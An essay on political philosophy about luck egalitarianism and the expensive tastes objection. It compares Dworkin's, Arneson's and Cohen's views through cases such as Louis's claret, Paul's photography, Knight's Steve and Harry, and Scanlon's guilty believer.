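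The comparison also needs a starting date. In 1989, Arneson required only that people have equal opportunities at some time, and that any later differences result from voluntary choice or negligence for which they are responsible. The postscript sets the date at the onset of adulthood. Teaching notes from Stanford University suggest a reason for this: children who would rather play than work at school do not seem responsible for that choice, at least up to a certain age. A taste for plovers' eggs that someone learned as a child at home is thus part of her starting point. Any such date is somewhat arbitrary, because a person who takes up claret at seventeen may understand the cost as well as someone who does so at nineteen.

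People who start with equal prospects can still do badly through no fault of their own. Lightning may strike one of two equally prudent people standing side by side. Arneson claimed in 1989 that any remaining inequality would come from factors within people's control, but in the postscript he called this "obviously false". He borrowed an example from the political philosopher Brian Barry, in which nurses secretly swap newborn babies at random in a society with great differences between rich and poor. Every baby then has the same prospects at birth, but the society is still far from just.

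Arneson therefore described a stricter version, on which people who are as prudent as anyone could reasonably expect must end up with equal welfare. Under this version, however, a fair bet between two willing and well-informed gamblers would violate equal opportunity when one loses. He left the choice between the versions open. The choice matters for someone whose claret doubles in price because his neighbours have started to drink it. If everyone faced the same risk of such a change on entering adulthood, he has no claim under the original version, but he does under the stricter one because he was not imprudent.

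Arneson also applied the theory to an expensive taste unrelated to luxury. Suppose society gave everyone an equal share in everyone else's working time. A gifted surgeon would then have to pay a great deal to keep her own hours free. Dworkin kept labour out of his auction because of this problem. The surgeon's wish to run her own life would be an expensive taste, and Arneson thought it plainly false that people in general choose whether to care about this. Under equal opportunity for welfare, society would count this cost, so a talented person would be neither better nor worse off because of her talent. The example is useful because few people would tell the surgeon, as they might tell a wine drinker, that she should have learned to want something else.

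### Paul's camera and the painful arms

Cohen agreed with Arneson about choice but thought welfare was too narrow a measure of how people fare. His principle of equal access to advantage requires removing any disadvantage in resources or welfare for which the sufferer is not responsible. He preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a weak or slow person may have the same opportunities as everyone else and still be unable to use them.

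Cohen and Dworkin both deny Louis compensation, but only Cohen does so because Louis chose his taste. Cohen would also deny compensation to someone whose abilities are weak because he recklessly failed to develop them. Cohen sees no moral difference between irresponsibly acquiring an expensive taste and irresponsibly losing a valuable resource.

Dworkin and Cohen reach different verdicts about Paul, who loves photography but cannot afford it, while Fred loves fishing and can easily pay for it. Paul's life is much less pleasant than Fred's as a result. Under Dworkin's envy test, Paul is owed nothing, because he could afford to go fishing as easily as Fred. But Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it, so Cohen thought equality required society to subsidise his photography, much as subsidised community leisure facilities already help people like him. Cohen noted that his account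 of justice therefore leaves less to market prices than Dworkin's.

Dworkin later replied, in words quoted by Clayton, that other people's preferences are not resources but "among the facts that fix what it is fair or unfair for me" to have. This answer works well when Paul competes with others for something scarce, as the two claret lovers did in the auction. But Cohen later imagined a case in which photography is expensive because too few people want to take pictures for manufacturers to make cameras on a large scale. Paul is not outbidding anyone for a camera, and his costs would fall if a neighbour took up photography. The camera's price still reflects labour and materials that other people could use, but Paul is worse off than Fred because too few people share his taste.

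Cohen gave the same two hobbies to Adrian and Claude, a pair from Dworkin's discussion of work. He agreed that Claude has a claim to redress if nobody will buy what Claude would enjoy making. But he called it "quite absurd" to refuse Claude the same redress for an expensive hobby, since Claude has no more control over other people's desires in one case than in the other.

He also described a man with two misfortunes, each a problem for a different theory. The man's legs are paralysed, so he needs an expensive wheelchair. Egalitarians would give him one before asking how unhappy the paralysis makes him. They would give one even to Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who needs very little to be happy. Cohen concluded that neither equal welfare nor equal opportunity for welfare can be all that egalitarians care about. Arneson answered in his postscript that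 we should not measure welfare by a person's actual beliefs and desires, so Tim may lack important parts of a good life however content he is. This gives the right result for Tim, but officials could not work out a person's welfare in this sense from what people say they want.

The man in Cohen's example can move his arms better than most people, but moving them causes severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would suppress. Cohen distinguished between what is difficult for a person and what is costly to them. Carrying a friend to Heathrow on the back of a bicycle is difficult but not costly for someone who enjoys that kind of challenge, while giving the friend £500 is costly but not difficult. Moving his arms is costly for the man but not difficult, so he does not lack a capacity in the ordinary sense. Cohen was sure that egalitarians would give him the medicine, and argued that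 their reason must be the pain. If Dworkin says the man lacks the resource of being able to avoid pain, he is using the language of resources to describe welfare.

In a less fanciful case, some people need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to feel as warm as others do in the same winter. They have an expensive taste in the technical sense, and it would be harsh to tell them to enjoy the cold.

Clayton thinks Dworkin can avoid the objection by applying the envy test to anything other people have that a person regards as beneficial. Nearly everyone would prefer arms that do not hurt, so the man whose arms hurt envies his neighbours and has a claim. This justifies providing the medicine, and presumably the fuel as well. But it also makes "resources" cover much of what Cohen meant by welfare, so the two theories disagree in fewer cases. They still disagree about Paul if he would rather be a frustrated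 photographer than a contented fisherman.

The three theories give different answers about Dworkin's Jude, who began with very modest wants, then read Hemingway and cultivated a desire to watch bullfights, but still needs less money than other people. Cohen argued that equal opportunity for welfare would keep Jude poor, because he could have chosen not to cultivate the desire, while Dworkin would give him a full share without asking about his tastes. Cohen would pay for the trips to Spain, since Jude would still have fewer resources than others and no more welfare. But he would expect Jude to accept somewhat less than the normal share, because Jude gets so much welfare out of what he has. This compromise is attractive, but it depends on adding resources and welfare together, and Cohen admitted that he had no systematic way of doing so and was not comfortable about his theory's victory over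 the other two.

### Avoiding the taste and getting rid of it

Cohen proposed asking two questions about any disadvantage, whether the person could have avoided it and whether she could overcome it now. Elsewhere in the same paper he combined them, writing that people are not responsible for tastes they could not have helped forming "and/or" could not now unform, and are responsible for tastes they could have forestalled "and/or" could now unlearn. Read literally, this makes people both responsible and not responsible for some tastes, such as an expensive taste that someone could not help forming while growing up but could now unlearn. Asking the two questions in order avoids this problem.

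| Could she have forestalled the taste? | Could she unlearn it now? | What justice owes her |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Nothing |
| No | Yes, for no more than compensation would cost | The cost of unlearning it |
| No | Yes, but only for more than compensation would cost | Compensation |
| No | No | Compensation |

Suppose satisfying someone's childhood taste would cost society £1,000 a year for thirty years, and a £5,000 course of training would rid her of it. Society should then offer her the course, and she cannot expect the £30,000 instead. If no such course exists, or it costs £50,000, she can expect compensation. Arneson reached a similar position by asking what it means to say that people are responsible for their preferences. If it means they could change them now, with more or less difficulty, society should still compensate them for at least the shortfall that adapting could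 not remove.

The calculation leaves out what unlearning the taste would be like for the person. A cheap course may be useless to someone who cannot change however hard she tries, or it may work but leave her miserable for years. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost applies here as it does to the painful arms, and a judge would have to consider both before concluding that £5,000 was the full cost.

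Ordinary law already reflects similar judgments about how hard it is to change a taste. Arneson notes that the law protects people from public nudity, which most of them deeply dislike and could learn to tolerate only with great difficulty, but not from the sight of badly dressed strollers. He does not regard the law as a guide to equality, and these rules also reflect how widely people share each aversion. But they suggest that officials can sometimes roughly judge, without examining anyone's history, how hard a taste is to change.

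The top row of the table is severe. Someone who foolishly took up an expensive interest at twenty and cannot get rid of it at sixty has no claim of justice, however hard she has tried. How severe this is depends partly on how much effort we expect people to make to avoid a taste. Cohen assumed that Jude could have resisted cultivating his desire for bullfights "at no great cost". He did not say what follows when the cost would have been high, as it might be for someone whose work and friendships all revolve around wine.

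A student's claim also depends on what she knew when she chose her hobby. Arneson held people to the foreseeable consequences of their choices, and Cohen wrote that the more relevant information a person had, the less cause she has to complain. A student who took up photography when film was cheap, with no reason to expect the price to rise, chose her hobby without knowing it would become expensive. By this standard, she has a stronger claim than a student who took it up knowing today's prices.

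Asking whether someone chose an expensive taste is not meant as a judgment on their character. Cohen thought that people may have all kinds of reasons for developing such a taste and that whether they do is their own business, but that it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab".

### Unchosen reasons for choosing

Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* that a test of this kind would not rule out compensation for anyone. As Clayton reports the argument, Louis chose to cultivate his taste because of a conviction about what was worth cultivating, and he did not choose that conviction. Nobody is the ultimate cause of his own tastes. If people should bear the cost only of tastes they have caused, nobody should bear the cost of any taste. Society would then owe Louis his claret, and equal access to welfare would become equality of welfare.

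Both of Dworkin's opponents had accepted much of the premise in 1989. Arneson wrote that it is "certainly always false" that our preferences result entirely from factors within our control, and Cohen wrote that no aspect of a person's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. Neither thought that people were responsible only for preferences they had wholly chosen. Cohen's test is whether Louis could have avoided the taste. His belief that claret would improve his life explains why he started training, but it does not show that he had to. People often believe that something would improve their lives but decide against it because of the price.

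Dworkin's own theory also relies on what people could have avoided. He leaves gamblers with their losses because they could have declined the bet, though nobody fully chooses his attitude to risk either. If unchosen convictions excuse Louis, unchosen attitudes to risk should excuse the gambler, and Dworkin can no longer separate option luck from brute luck. He could reply that the gambler had a fair chance to keep his money, whatever caused his attitude to risk, but the same reasoning applies to Louis, who had a fair chance to keep his old tastes despite his admiration for claret.

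The collapse argument therefore fails as a general objection, but it points to a weakness in Cohen's treatment of particular people. The more strongly Louis believes that a life without claret is a poor one, the more he would have sacrificed by not cultivating the taste. If having to make a large sacrifice to avoid a taste counts in a person's favour, Louis's claim grows with the strength of his conviction, which is awkward for a theory that was supposed to rule out that claim. In 2004 Cohen revised his view to account for tastes that rest on judgments of value.

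### The free will problem

Someone could extend Dworkin's argument beyond tastes and say that nobody ever makes the kind of choice that would justify leaving them worse off than others. Arneson accepted that his principle would then be no different from equality of welfare. The two differ only if people are sometimes responsible for their choices, either because causes do not settle everything people do or because people can be responsible even for choices that are caused. If hard determinism is true, causes settle everything, nobody is responsible for anything, and the two principles are equivalent. A judge applying Arneson's principle might therefore have to know whether people are ever responsible for their choices before she could reject Louis's claim.

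Cohen admitted that egalitarians might be "up to our necks in the free will problem", and said that this was just tough luck, since an argument can lead somewhere difficult without being mistaken. But he also thought that his theory did not need a sharp line between genuine choices and everything else. Choices can be more or less genuine, and people should receive redress to the extent that their disadvantage does not reflect genuine choice. A judge can therefore say that the student who saw the price list has less cause for complaint than the one who did not, without deciding exactly how much information a person needs to count as having chosen.

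This answer is more successful against the practical worry than the philosophical one. Whether or not determinism is true, people differ in how much they knew and what alternatives they had, so a judge can compare them without settling that debate. But she has to assume that these differences make it fair to treat people differently. A hard determinist denies this and would say that no claimant, including Louis, is responsible at all.

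Cohen criticised Rawls for giving no reward to people who are partly responsible for their effort. By the same appeal to degrees, a person who is partly responsible for an expensive taste should bear part of the cost and receive help with the rest. Cohen also held that nothing about a person's situation is wholly due to genuine choice, so it seems that even Louis should get a little help, though Cohen does not mention this implication.

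### What officials would have to ask

A judge who applied the test to everyone would have to ask when people acquired their tastes, what they knew at the time, and how hard they had tried to change them. Cohen mocked this by imagining a visitor from the "Ministry of Equality" who wants to know whether the householder is unusually happy today. Arneson thought that government agencies would be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts they needed, and that citizens would rightly hesitate to give them the power to find out.

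Neither Cohen nor Arneson took this as a reason to change the principle. Cohen presented his view as a claim about what people should have equal amounts of, subject to limits set by other values. Privacy may be one such value, and a society can protect it without denying that Paul's disadvantage is unjust. Arneson suggested that governments might use equal resources as a rough stand-in for equal opportunity, in which case the policies his theory supports might not differ much from those of Rawls or Dworkin. He recommended testing the theories on cases where we have good information about people's prospects, to see whether that information affects our judgment of what equality requires.

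This is a reasonable answer to an objection about privacy, but it is less satisfactory if the questions are also demeaning. To get help, Paul might have to persuade an official that he cannot enjoy what other people enjoy, and the official would have to decide whether to believe him. An egalitarian who cares about how citizens treat one another could object on grounds of equality itself, so Cohen's allowance for other values would not cover the objection. Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is a well-known source of such doubts. According to Stanford University's notes, it argues that equality of opportunity for welfare focuses on distribution at the expense of egalitarian relationships, which may require compensating even people who are responsible for their situation.

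Luck egalitarians can avoid much of the questioning by helping whole groups at once. A public darkroom would help Paul without requiring him to prove anything, and the guardrails Arneson mentions protect every careless visitor without an interview. But a darkroom is also open to people who deliberately cultivated a love of photography, and it doesn't help someone whose unchosen taste nobody else shares. Help given with fewer questions will therefore follow the distinction between chosen and unchosen tastes less closely.

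This defense of the theory also assumes that we can settle what justice requires before considering what officials can find out. Volacu and Dervis (2016), in *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection*, argue that Cohen's appeal to responsibility does not adequately answer the expensive tastes problem for "fact-sensitive" theories, roughly those whose principles of justice depend partly on facts about the world. Someone who holds such a theory may not be able to treat the limits on what officials can know as a separate, practical matter.

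Volacu and Dervis try to defend equality of welfare by combining it with other values. One of their proposals limits equality by a weak Pareto constraint, which would normally rule out an arrangement if another would make everyone better off. A constraint like this might distinguish between tastes. Suppose that ten people, including Louis, each have 10 units of welfare until Louis cultivates his expensive taste, and that keeping them equal then leaves each with 9. If Louis would have kept his old tastes had he known that nobody would pay for new ones, a rule against paying would have left everyone better off. The same rule would not help Paul, who had no cheaper taste to keep.

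Volacu and Dervis think that both this proposal and one that limits equality by a utilitarian constraint consistently separate the tastes society should compensate from those it should not. They reject both proposals for their other unattractive implications, and prefer to limit equality of welfare by considerations of fairness. Anyone who defends a theory of that kind has to meet Dworkin's original challenge to welfare egalitarians to explain why paying Louis would be unfair without assuming that he and his neighbours were already entitled to particular shares.

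## Asking whether the holder endorses the taste

Dworkin thought it mattered whether people wanted to keep their tastes, though he refused to ask how they had acquired them. He made an exception for what he called cravings or obsessions, which are tastes a person wishes he did not have because they interfere with his plans and leave him frustrated or even in pain when unsatisfied. Equality of resources treats a craving as a handicap, so its holder may have a claim to compensation, while someone who is glad of an equally expensive taste has none. Cohen eventually reached almost the opposite view, that believing in an expensive taste strengthens a person's claim.

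### Cravings and convictions

Clayton reports one of Dworkin's later examples, in which a man finds tap water unbearable compared with bottled water. The man sees no good reason for his taste and would rather be rid of it. It plays no part in his idea of a good life and makes the life he wants harder to afford, as a bad leg might. Dworkin accepted that justice could in principle require other people to help the man.

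Most people see most of their tastes differently. Someone who has decided that Mozart is more intriguing than hip-hop does not consider this a misfortune, and Dworkin thought it would be "bizarre" for him to ask his fellow citizens for compensation on that ground. His convictions about music, like Jill's about what makes a life worthwhile, belong to his person and not to his circumstances. Dworkin believed the same was true of the great majority of expensive tastes, whether or not their holders had chosen them.

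Many ordinary likings fit neither description. A woman who prefers plovers' eggs because her family served them may not believe the eggs have any special merit, and may not want to lose the preference. The argument about convictions doesn't show that she should bear the cost, since she has no conviction about eggs, and the exception for cravings doesn't cover her, since she doesn't mind having the taste. She presumably gets no compensation, since Dworkin treats compensation as the exception, but he needs his argument about fair prices to explain why she should get none.

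### Cohen's four objections

Cohen pointed out in 1989 that Dworkin's description of a craving combines two features. The holder wishes he did not have the taste, and the taste threatens him with frustration and pain. If the pain grounds his claim, Dworkin is compensating him for low welfare, which equality of resources is supposed to rule out. Cohen therefore took the wish to be the crucial feature, and he raised four objections to relying on it.

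An addict may want a drug every day without ever asking himself whether he wants to go on wanting it, and so never form a wish to be rid of the craving. It seems unfair to deny him help while helping a more thoughtful addict with the same craving. Dworkin could ask what the unreflective addict would wish if he thought about it. But officials would then be relying on a wish the man does not have, and much of the appeal of Dworkin's approach is that it takes people's own attitudes as they are.

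Other people reflect at length and still do not reject the taste that hampers them. Paul, the frustrated photographer, might not want to lose his desire to take pictures. Someone who loves music that is expensive to hear has a reason to regret the preference, since it frustrates him, but he may have better reasons to keep it. Cohen thought that such a person would typically regret only the cost. In a perfect world, he would choose to have the same taste and for it to be cheap to satisfy. He can take responsibility for being the kind of person who loves this music while reasonably denying responsibility for how much it costs.

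Cohen also asked why anyone would keep a taste he does not want. He probably cannot help it, and Cohen suspected that people want to compensate him more because he cannot help having the taste than because he dislikes it. If a wise teacher had warned the music lover that his interest would bring him frustration, and he had cultivated it anyway, Dworkin would probably be less sympathetic, although the man would dislike his taste just as much.

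The same difficulty arises if Louis grows sick of claret after twenty years but still cannot enjoy anything cheaper. His taste now meets the definition of a craving, and it would be strange if he gained a claim to compensation by changing his mind. Clayton discusses a similar person, whose convictions once kept him from working hard for money and who now envies the people who did. Clayton thinks an egalitarian may reasonably refuse to compensate him if his earlier convictions did not come from ignorance, poverty or prejudice. This answer is sensible and would apply to Louis too, but it means a resource egalitarian sometimes has to look into people's histories after all.

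In Cohen's last case, someone has acquired an expensive taste innocently, and society can offer him a cheap and inoffensive therapy to rid him of it. Cohen thought the person should get the therapy free if he agrees to it, whether he gives up the taste with relief or with some regret. Cohen concluded that identifying with a taste matters to justice only as a sign that the person has chosen it.

A lover of Alban Berg's music might refuse the therapy because he believes that Berg is worth hearing. Under Cohen's usual rule, a person who can cheaply overcome a disadvantage can ask only for the cost of overcoming it, but Cohen hesitated to apply it here. He observed that the high price of hearing Berg's music has nothing to do with why most of its admirers prefer it to be-bop. Cohen thought it might therefore be right to provide a concert hall even for people who turned down the chance to lose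 their highbrow tastes. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's conclusion about therapy, because the music lover's conviction supports his claim even though he has chosen to keep the taste.

### Responsibility for the price

Cohen returned to the problem in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), a chapter in *Dworkin and His Critics*, edited by Justine Burley. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, examines two revisions that Cohen made there. One changes the question Cohen had used in 1989 to distinguish among expensive tastes. He had asked whether people were responsible for having the tastes, and he now said that he should have asked whether they were responsible for their tastes being expensive.

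Knight's example of Steve and Harry shows the difference between responsibility for a taste and responsibility for its expense. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, while Steve gets 1 from a hamburger and 10 from a steak. Each has £10. When both foods cost £2, each man can buy five of his favourite and reach 50 units. Then the price of a steak rises to £10. Harry can still reach 50 units, but Steve can reach only 10, by buying one steak. Steve used to share Harry's taste and deliberately cultivated his present one, which he can no longer change. He has no claim if responsibility for the taste is what matters, but he has one if responsibility for its expense is what matters, provided that he could not have foreseen the price rise.

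Dworkin's essay "Replies", in the same collection, named the two kinds of misfortune. People have bad *preference luck* when they are unlucky to have expensive preferences, and bad *price luck* when they are unlucky in how much their preferences cost. Steve set out to acquire his love of steak, so he did not have bad preference luck, but he had bad price luck when the price rose. The islander who lost half his wine when a neighbour took to claret also had bad price luck, and Dworkin thought that he had no claim.

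Cohen said he had already made his concern with expense "abundantly clear" in 1989. Knight disagrees, noting that the only passage Cohen cites appears in additional comments on Dworkin, after the main argument. But Cohen could have cited a better passage from his reply to Scanlon, where he favoured a person who developed an interest before it became expensive for reasons no one could have foreseen. The revision therefore seems to correct Cohen's wording more than his view.

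### Tastes that rest on judgments

The other revision changes whom Cohen would compensate. He distinguished *judgmental* tastes, which rest on the holder's judgment that their object is valuable, from *brute* tastes, which do not. His example of a brute taste was his own liking for Diet Coke, which he did not particularly approve of. He no longer thought that people must pay for an expensive judgmental taste merely because they chose to develop it or could now school themselves out of it. Because they believe in the taste, Cohen argued, nobody can reasonably expect them to have avoided it or to get rid of it. Expecting them to go without because of the price would ask them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Knight refers readers of this passage to Terry Price's earlier article, *Egalitarian Justice, Luck, and the Costs of Chosen Ends* (1999).

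The table compares the verdicts. It assumes that all four tastes are expensive, that their holders cannot now lose them, and that those who chose their tastes could foresee the cost.

| Taste | Dworkin | Cohen in 1989 | Cohen in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unchosen aversion to tap water, which the holder wants to lose | Compensation | Compensation | Compensation |
| An unchosen love of Berg, which the holder endorses | None | Compensation | Compensation |
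| A love of claret, cultivated because the holder thinks it valuable | None | None | Compensation |
| A chosen liking for Diet Coke, based on no judgment of value | None, unless the holder wants to lose it | None | None |

The claret lover in the third row could be Louis. Cohen denied him compensation in 1989, but his new view seems to require egalitarians to pay for Louis's taste unless one of Cohen's exceptions applies.

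Cohen recognised that he was using Dworkin's reason for withholding compensation as a reason for offering it. Dworkin concludes that a music lover who believes in his taste cannot regard it as bad luck, while Cohen concludes that he cannot reasonably be expected to give it up. Both conclusions may be true, because a person can be glad that he loves Berg and unlucky that Berg is expensive. The man's identification with his taste therefore does not settle whether he should be compensated. Dworkin also has to show that bad luck in prices gives no one a claim to compensation, and Cohen has to show that other people should help pay for a conviction they may not share.

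### Snobs and gamblers

Cohen strongly hinted that he would still refuse compensation to two groups with judgmental tastes: snobs, who welcome their tastes being expensive, and people who develop a taste hoping to be able to afford it and then find that they can't. Knight is puzzled by these exceptions, as was Dworkin in his reply, because both groups also act on judgments of value. Knight sees no reason in what Cohen wrote for treating them differently from other people with judgmental tastes.

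Cohen's appeal to luck gives him a reason to refuse snobs compensation. If a man values a wine partly because few people can afford it, he would be disappointed if the price fell, so he can hardly call the high price bad luck. Cohen could refuse him on that ground, however sincerely he believes in his snobbish ideal, and still compensate a claret lover who would be delighted to find the same wine for £5.

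The exception for gamblers is harder to justify. Two people might take up opera because they believe it is worth loving. One expects a promotion that would pay for the tickets and does not get it. The other knows from the start that he will never be able to afford them. If the first gets nothing because he gambled, while the second gets compensation because no one could expect him to act against his convictions, the more prudent of the two has the weaker claim. Cohen could avoid this by refusing both, but he would give up most of what he just conceded to people who choose judgmental tastes. He could also compensate both and drop the exception.

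### Jerry's first sip

Knight raises a more general problem by asking what a chosen brute taste would look like. Chosen brute tastes are the only expensive tastes that clearly go uncompensated under Cohen's new view, apart from those that people could lose without any sacrifice. If hardly any chosen brute tastes exist, the view is very close to equality of welfare.

The timing of the judgment matters. Suppose someone develops an expensive taste and only later comes to believe in it. Avoiding the taste would not have gone against her convictions at the time, so Knight thinks Cohen has no reason to excuse her choice. Only a judgment she held before she acquired the taste, which Knight calls "preidentification", could excuse it.

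He then considers how a man called Jerry might have come to like Diet Coke. If his parents brought him up to like it, or a barman served it to him by mistake and he loved it from the first sip, he did not choose the taste. If he set out to acquire the taste, he must have seen some value in doing so, because his behaviour would otherwise be inexplicable. That makes the taste judgmental. The taste could be both chosen and brute only if it resulted from something he did for another reason.

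If Jerry was only curious about the flavour, he could have avoided the taste only by acting against his judgment that he ought to find out what Diet Coke was like. If he makes his decisions by rolling dice, and the number for Diet Coke came up, he could have refused the drink only by acting against his belief in living that way. Knight adds that it makes no difference how unlikely Jerry was to get hooked. Even if the chance was one in a million, he had to follow or contradict his own judgment when he decided whether to take the sip.

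Cohen can respond to these cases in two ways, and Knight thinks both are unsatisfactory. If only judgments about the object of the taste count, Cohen would compensate a connoisseur but not the curious Jerry, although each would have had to act against his own judgment to avoid his taste. Knight considers this distinction morally arbitrary. If every judgment that led to the taste counts, nearly all chosen tastes qualify for compensation. The only exception is a taste formed on pure impulse, by a Jerry so impetuous that it has never occurred to him to deliberate more before acting. Knight argues that expecting this Jerry to act against his temperament would be even less reasonable than expecting others to act against their convictions.

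That leaves expensive tastes that people could lose without expense or inconvenience. Equality of welfare would compensate someone who obstinately kept such a taste, but Cohen would not. Yet getting rid of a taste nearly always takes some time or money, and a person who deliberately keeps one he could lose without either presumably believes he has a good reason to. Cohen would have to explain why that judgment doesn't excuse him when other judgments do.

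In 2004 Dworkin repeated his argument that equal opportunity for welfare collapses into equality of welfare, because nobody ultimately chooses his tastes. Cohen answered that the two principles would still differ even if they paid out the same sums. Knight points out that this answer doesn't protect the new view, which gives people a reason to expect compensation even for tastes they did choose. The new view is also open to Dworkin's original objection. Louis acted on a judgment of value from the start, and Dworkin thought this made his claim, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked.

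Knight's argument works well against the idea that any judgment of value excuses an expensive taste. Cohen's reason was narrower, because it concerned what is deep in a person, and leaving his curiosity about a drink unsatisfied would hardly alienate Jerry from anything deep. Jerry and the connoisseur also differ after they have acquired their tastes. A connoisseur who loves Berg and cannot afford to hear him goes without something he thinks important, perhaps for years, while Jerry, if he cannot afford Diet Coke, misses a drink he doesn't think much of. Knight gives this difference little weight because he is concerned with whether each man could reasonably have avoided acquiring the taste.

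Relying on this difference would commit Cohen to more than he accepted. The woman who came to believe in her taste only after acquiring it also goes without something she thinks important, so she would have a claim too. He would also have to vary the compensation by how deeply people believe in their tastes, with less for a passing enthusiasm and more for a lifelong devotion. Knight notes that Cohen doesn't seem to consider such differences in depth and appears to assume that people identify strongly with their judgmental tastes.

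### Whether conviction reduces responsibility

Knight suggests that egalitarians could take account of people's convictions without changing Cohen's original principle, by holding that a person is less responsible for developing a taste if avoiding it would have meant acting against her own judgment. Resisting a love of the theatre might cause great anguish to one person who endorses that love and hardly any to another. The harder and more painful it would have been to resist, the less responsible a person may be for the resulting expense.

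A judge who took this approach would ask where the person's conviction came from, whether she knew what acting on it would cost, and how other people with similar convictions and information behave. The answer would also depend partly on which account of free will is correct. Knight objects to any principle that compensates people for acting on their convictions whatever the answers to these questions. He claims only that conviction *might* reduce responsibility, and he is not convinced that justice demands such compensation at all.

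This proposal has the advantage that it can treat people differently according to how hard it was for them to avoid their tastes. But acting on a conviction usually looks like a clear case of responsible action. Suppose a man gives away his savings because he believes in a cause and would have been ashamed not to. Few people would say his belief made him less responsible for the gift, though they might say that of someone who gave because he could not stand up to a persistent fundraiser. Acting against a conviction is often painful because the person understands his reasons, and having reasons is different from being unable to resist an impulse.

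Cohen's 2004 position avoids this difficulty because he can say that Louis is fully responsible for cultivating his taste and also that it would be unreasonable to make him bear the cost. But the bread lover who would have to contribute had no part in Louis's decision and may see no value in claret. Saying that it is unreasonable to charge Louis does not explain why it is reasonable to charge the bread lover.

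### The continuity test

Dworkin's case against compensation can also be stated without any claim about responsibility. Clayton presents it as a test of whether someone is disadvantaged at all, which he calls the first-person test. A person can demand compensation from another only if she regards herself as worse off than he is, all things considered. This is also known as the continuity test, because it requires people to judge their shares by the standards they use in the rest of their lives.

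On this view, an unchosen taste may be a matter of luck without being bad luck. Clayton supports the view with a strong example. David and Michael live in the same circumstances and both want to play football. Michael then happens to acquire a taste for cricket, which is more expensive, and his welfare falls. But he welcomes the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. If the state made David contribute to Michael's cricket, it would be compensating Michael for something he regards as good fortune. Equality of welfare requires this compensation, and Cohen's view seems to require it too if Michael could not have helped acquiring the taste.

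The test still allows complaints about welfare from people who value welfare for its own sake. Dworkin called them "buzz addicts" if they seek enjoyment and "tick addicts" if they seek to satisfy as many desires as possible. A buzz addict who would get more enjoyment from fishing would gladly take over Fred's love of it, and can say that Fred is better off. Clayton argues that Paul cannot make the same complaint, even though he too wants welfare and has less of it than Fred, because Paul wants welfare *from photography*. He would not accept Fred's level of welfare if it came from fishing, so he cannot consistently ask officials to compare the two of them by their levels of welfare alone.

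The test is appealing partly because officials do not need a list of goods that everyone is supposed to value. Citizens with very different ideas of a good life can each say what they lack by their own standards. Some of Dworkin's defenders add an argument based on his distinction between integrated and detached values. Roughly, we can work out what a detached value requires by considering it alone, while what an integrated value requires depends partly on other things we care about. If equality is integrated, we should judge a measure of equality partly by how it affects related ideals. One of these is a community whose members justify their claims to each other. The test promotes this ideal by preventing people from basing their claims on comparisons they would reject in their own lives.

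A critic can answer that equality is a detached value, so whether Paul is unfairly worse off than Fred is a separate question from what kind of public argument is good for a community. Cohen would probably sympathise with this, since he held that considerations such as privacy can make a policy wrong without making the remaining inequality just. The defence from community is therefore likely to persuade mainly people who already accept that values depend on one another.

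### Regretting only the price

Cohen's typical music lover is a harder case for the test than Michael. Suppose Nora loves Berg and can afford one concert a year. Her neighbour Ben has the same income, loves bebop and hears it every week. Nora regrets only the price of her tickets, and she would not exchange her taste for Ben's because she thinks Berg's music is better.

Nora might say that concerts are expensive because so few of her neighbours appreciate Berg, and that her life is worse as a result. Clayton considers the same complaint from Paul, who lives among people with no interest in photography. He accepts that Paul may make the complaint in good faith, but argues that it doesn't show that Paul is worse off *than anyone else*. A man who cannot run a mile in under three minutes might have a better life if he could, but nobody else can do it either. Similarly, Nora would be better off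 in a world with cheaper concerts, but Ben doesn't live in that world either.

The comparison with running is not quite fair to Nora, because nobody runs a three-minute mile, whereas Ben does hear the music he loves. She can compare how far each of them manages to live the way they think best, and by that standard she is behind him.

Whether her comparison passes the continuity test depends on how we state the test. Clayton sometimes asks whether a person would prefer to have someone else's taste, and sometimes whether she regards her own life as less successful than the other person's. Nora can refuse Ben's taste and still believe that his life is going better than hers. A mother whose child is seriously ill would not exchange him for the healthy child next door, but she may truthfully say that she has the harder life. She refuses because she loves her son, so we cannot infer from her refusal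 that she thinks she is as well off as her neighbour.

Tiny Tim creates the opposite problem. He has a claim if the test is whether he would rather have another person's physical powers, since he would presumably prefer legs that work. But if the test is whether he considers his life as successful as anyone's, he may be so contented that he loses his claim to a wheelchair. A defender of the test can protect Tim's claim by comparing particular advantages instead of whole lives. But Nora can then name a particular advantage too, since Ben can afford to hear what he loves.

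Clayton also considers the reply that someone like Nora is worse off in one respect, even if she is not worse off overall. He answers that some people with expensive tastes attach no importance to welfare and so have no complaint even in one respect. For everyone else, the loss matters to equality only if comparisons of welfare matter to it, and he thinks Dworkin has shown that they do not. Cohen believes that they do, so this answer will not persuade him.

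The test therefore gives Dworkin a good reason to refuse Michael, who thinks he is better off with his expensive taste, but a much weaker reason to refuse Nora if she sincerely believes that Ben's life is going better than hers. Dworkin would have to tell her that the ticket price is fair because the musicians and the hall could otherwise provide something other people want.

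## Costs that come from religion and culture

Nora would be glad if tickets to hear Berg became cheaper, because nothing she loves about the music depends on the price. Religious believers often see their burdens differently. A man whose faith teaches him that he is a sinner may feel painfully guilty for most of his life and believe he should. He has less welfare than his neighbours and may never have chosen his religion, so Cohen's original rule seems to give him a claim to compensation.

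### The guilty believer

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, used a case like this against equality of welfare. He thought that people of different faiths, or of none, could recognise a shared interest in being able to follow their convictions. That interest supports protection against discrimination, opportunities for observance, and freedom to read and circulate religious writings. In his view, once everyone has a fair share of these, justice requires nothing more for religion, and how much satisfaction people get from their faith is not a matter for public policy.

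A person's religion depends a good deal on where he grew up, and some religions leave their followers less happy than others do. Someone who believes in equal welfare would therefore have to treat an especially guilt-inducing faith as bad luck and compensate people for having acquired it. Scanlon found this "distinctly odd". Compensation might defeat the purpose of a religious burden by making it lighter. Compensating believers also treats their belief as a misfortune, though they hold it because they think it is right.

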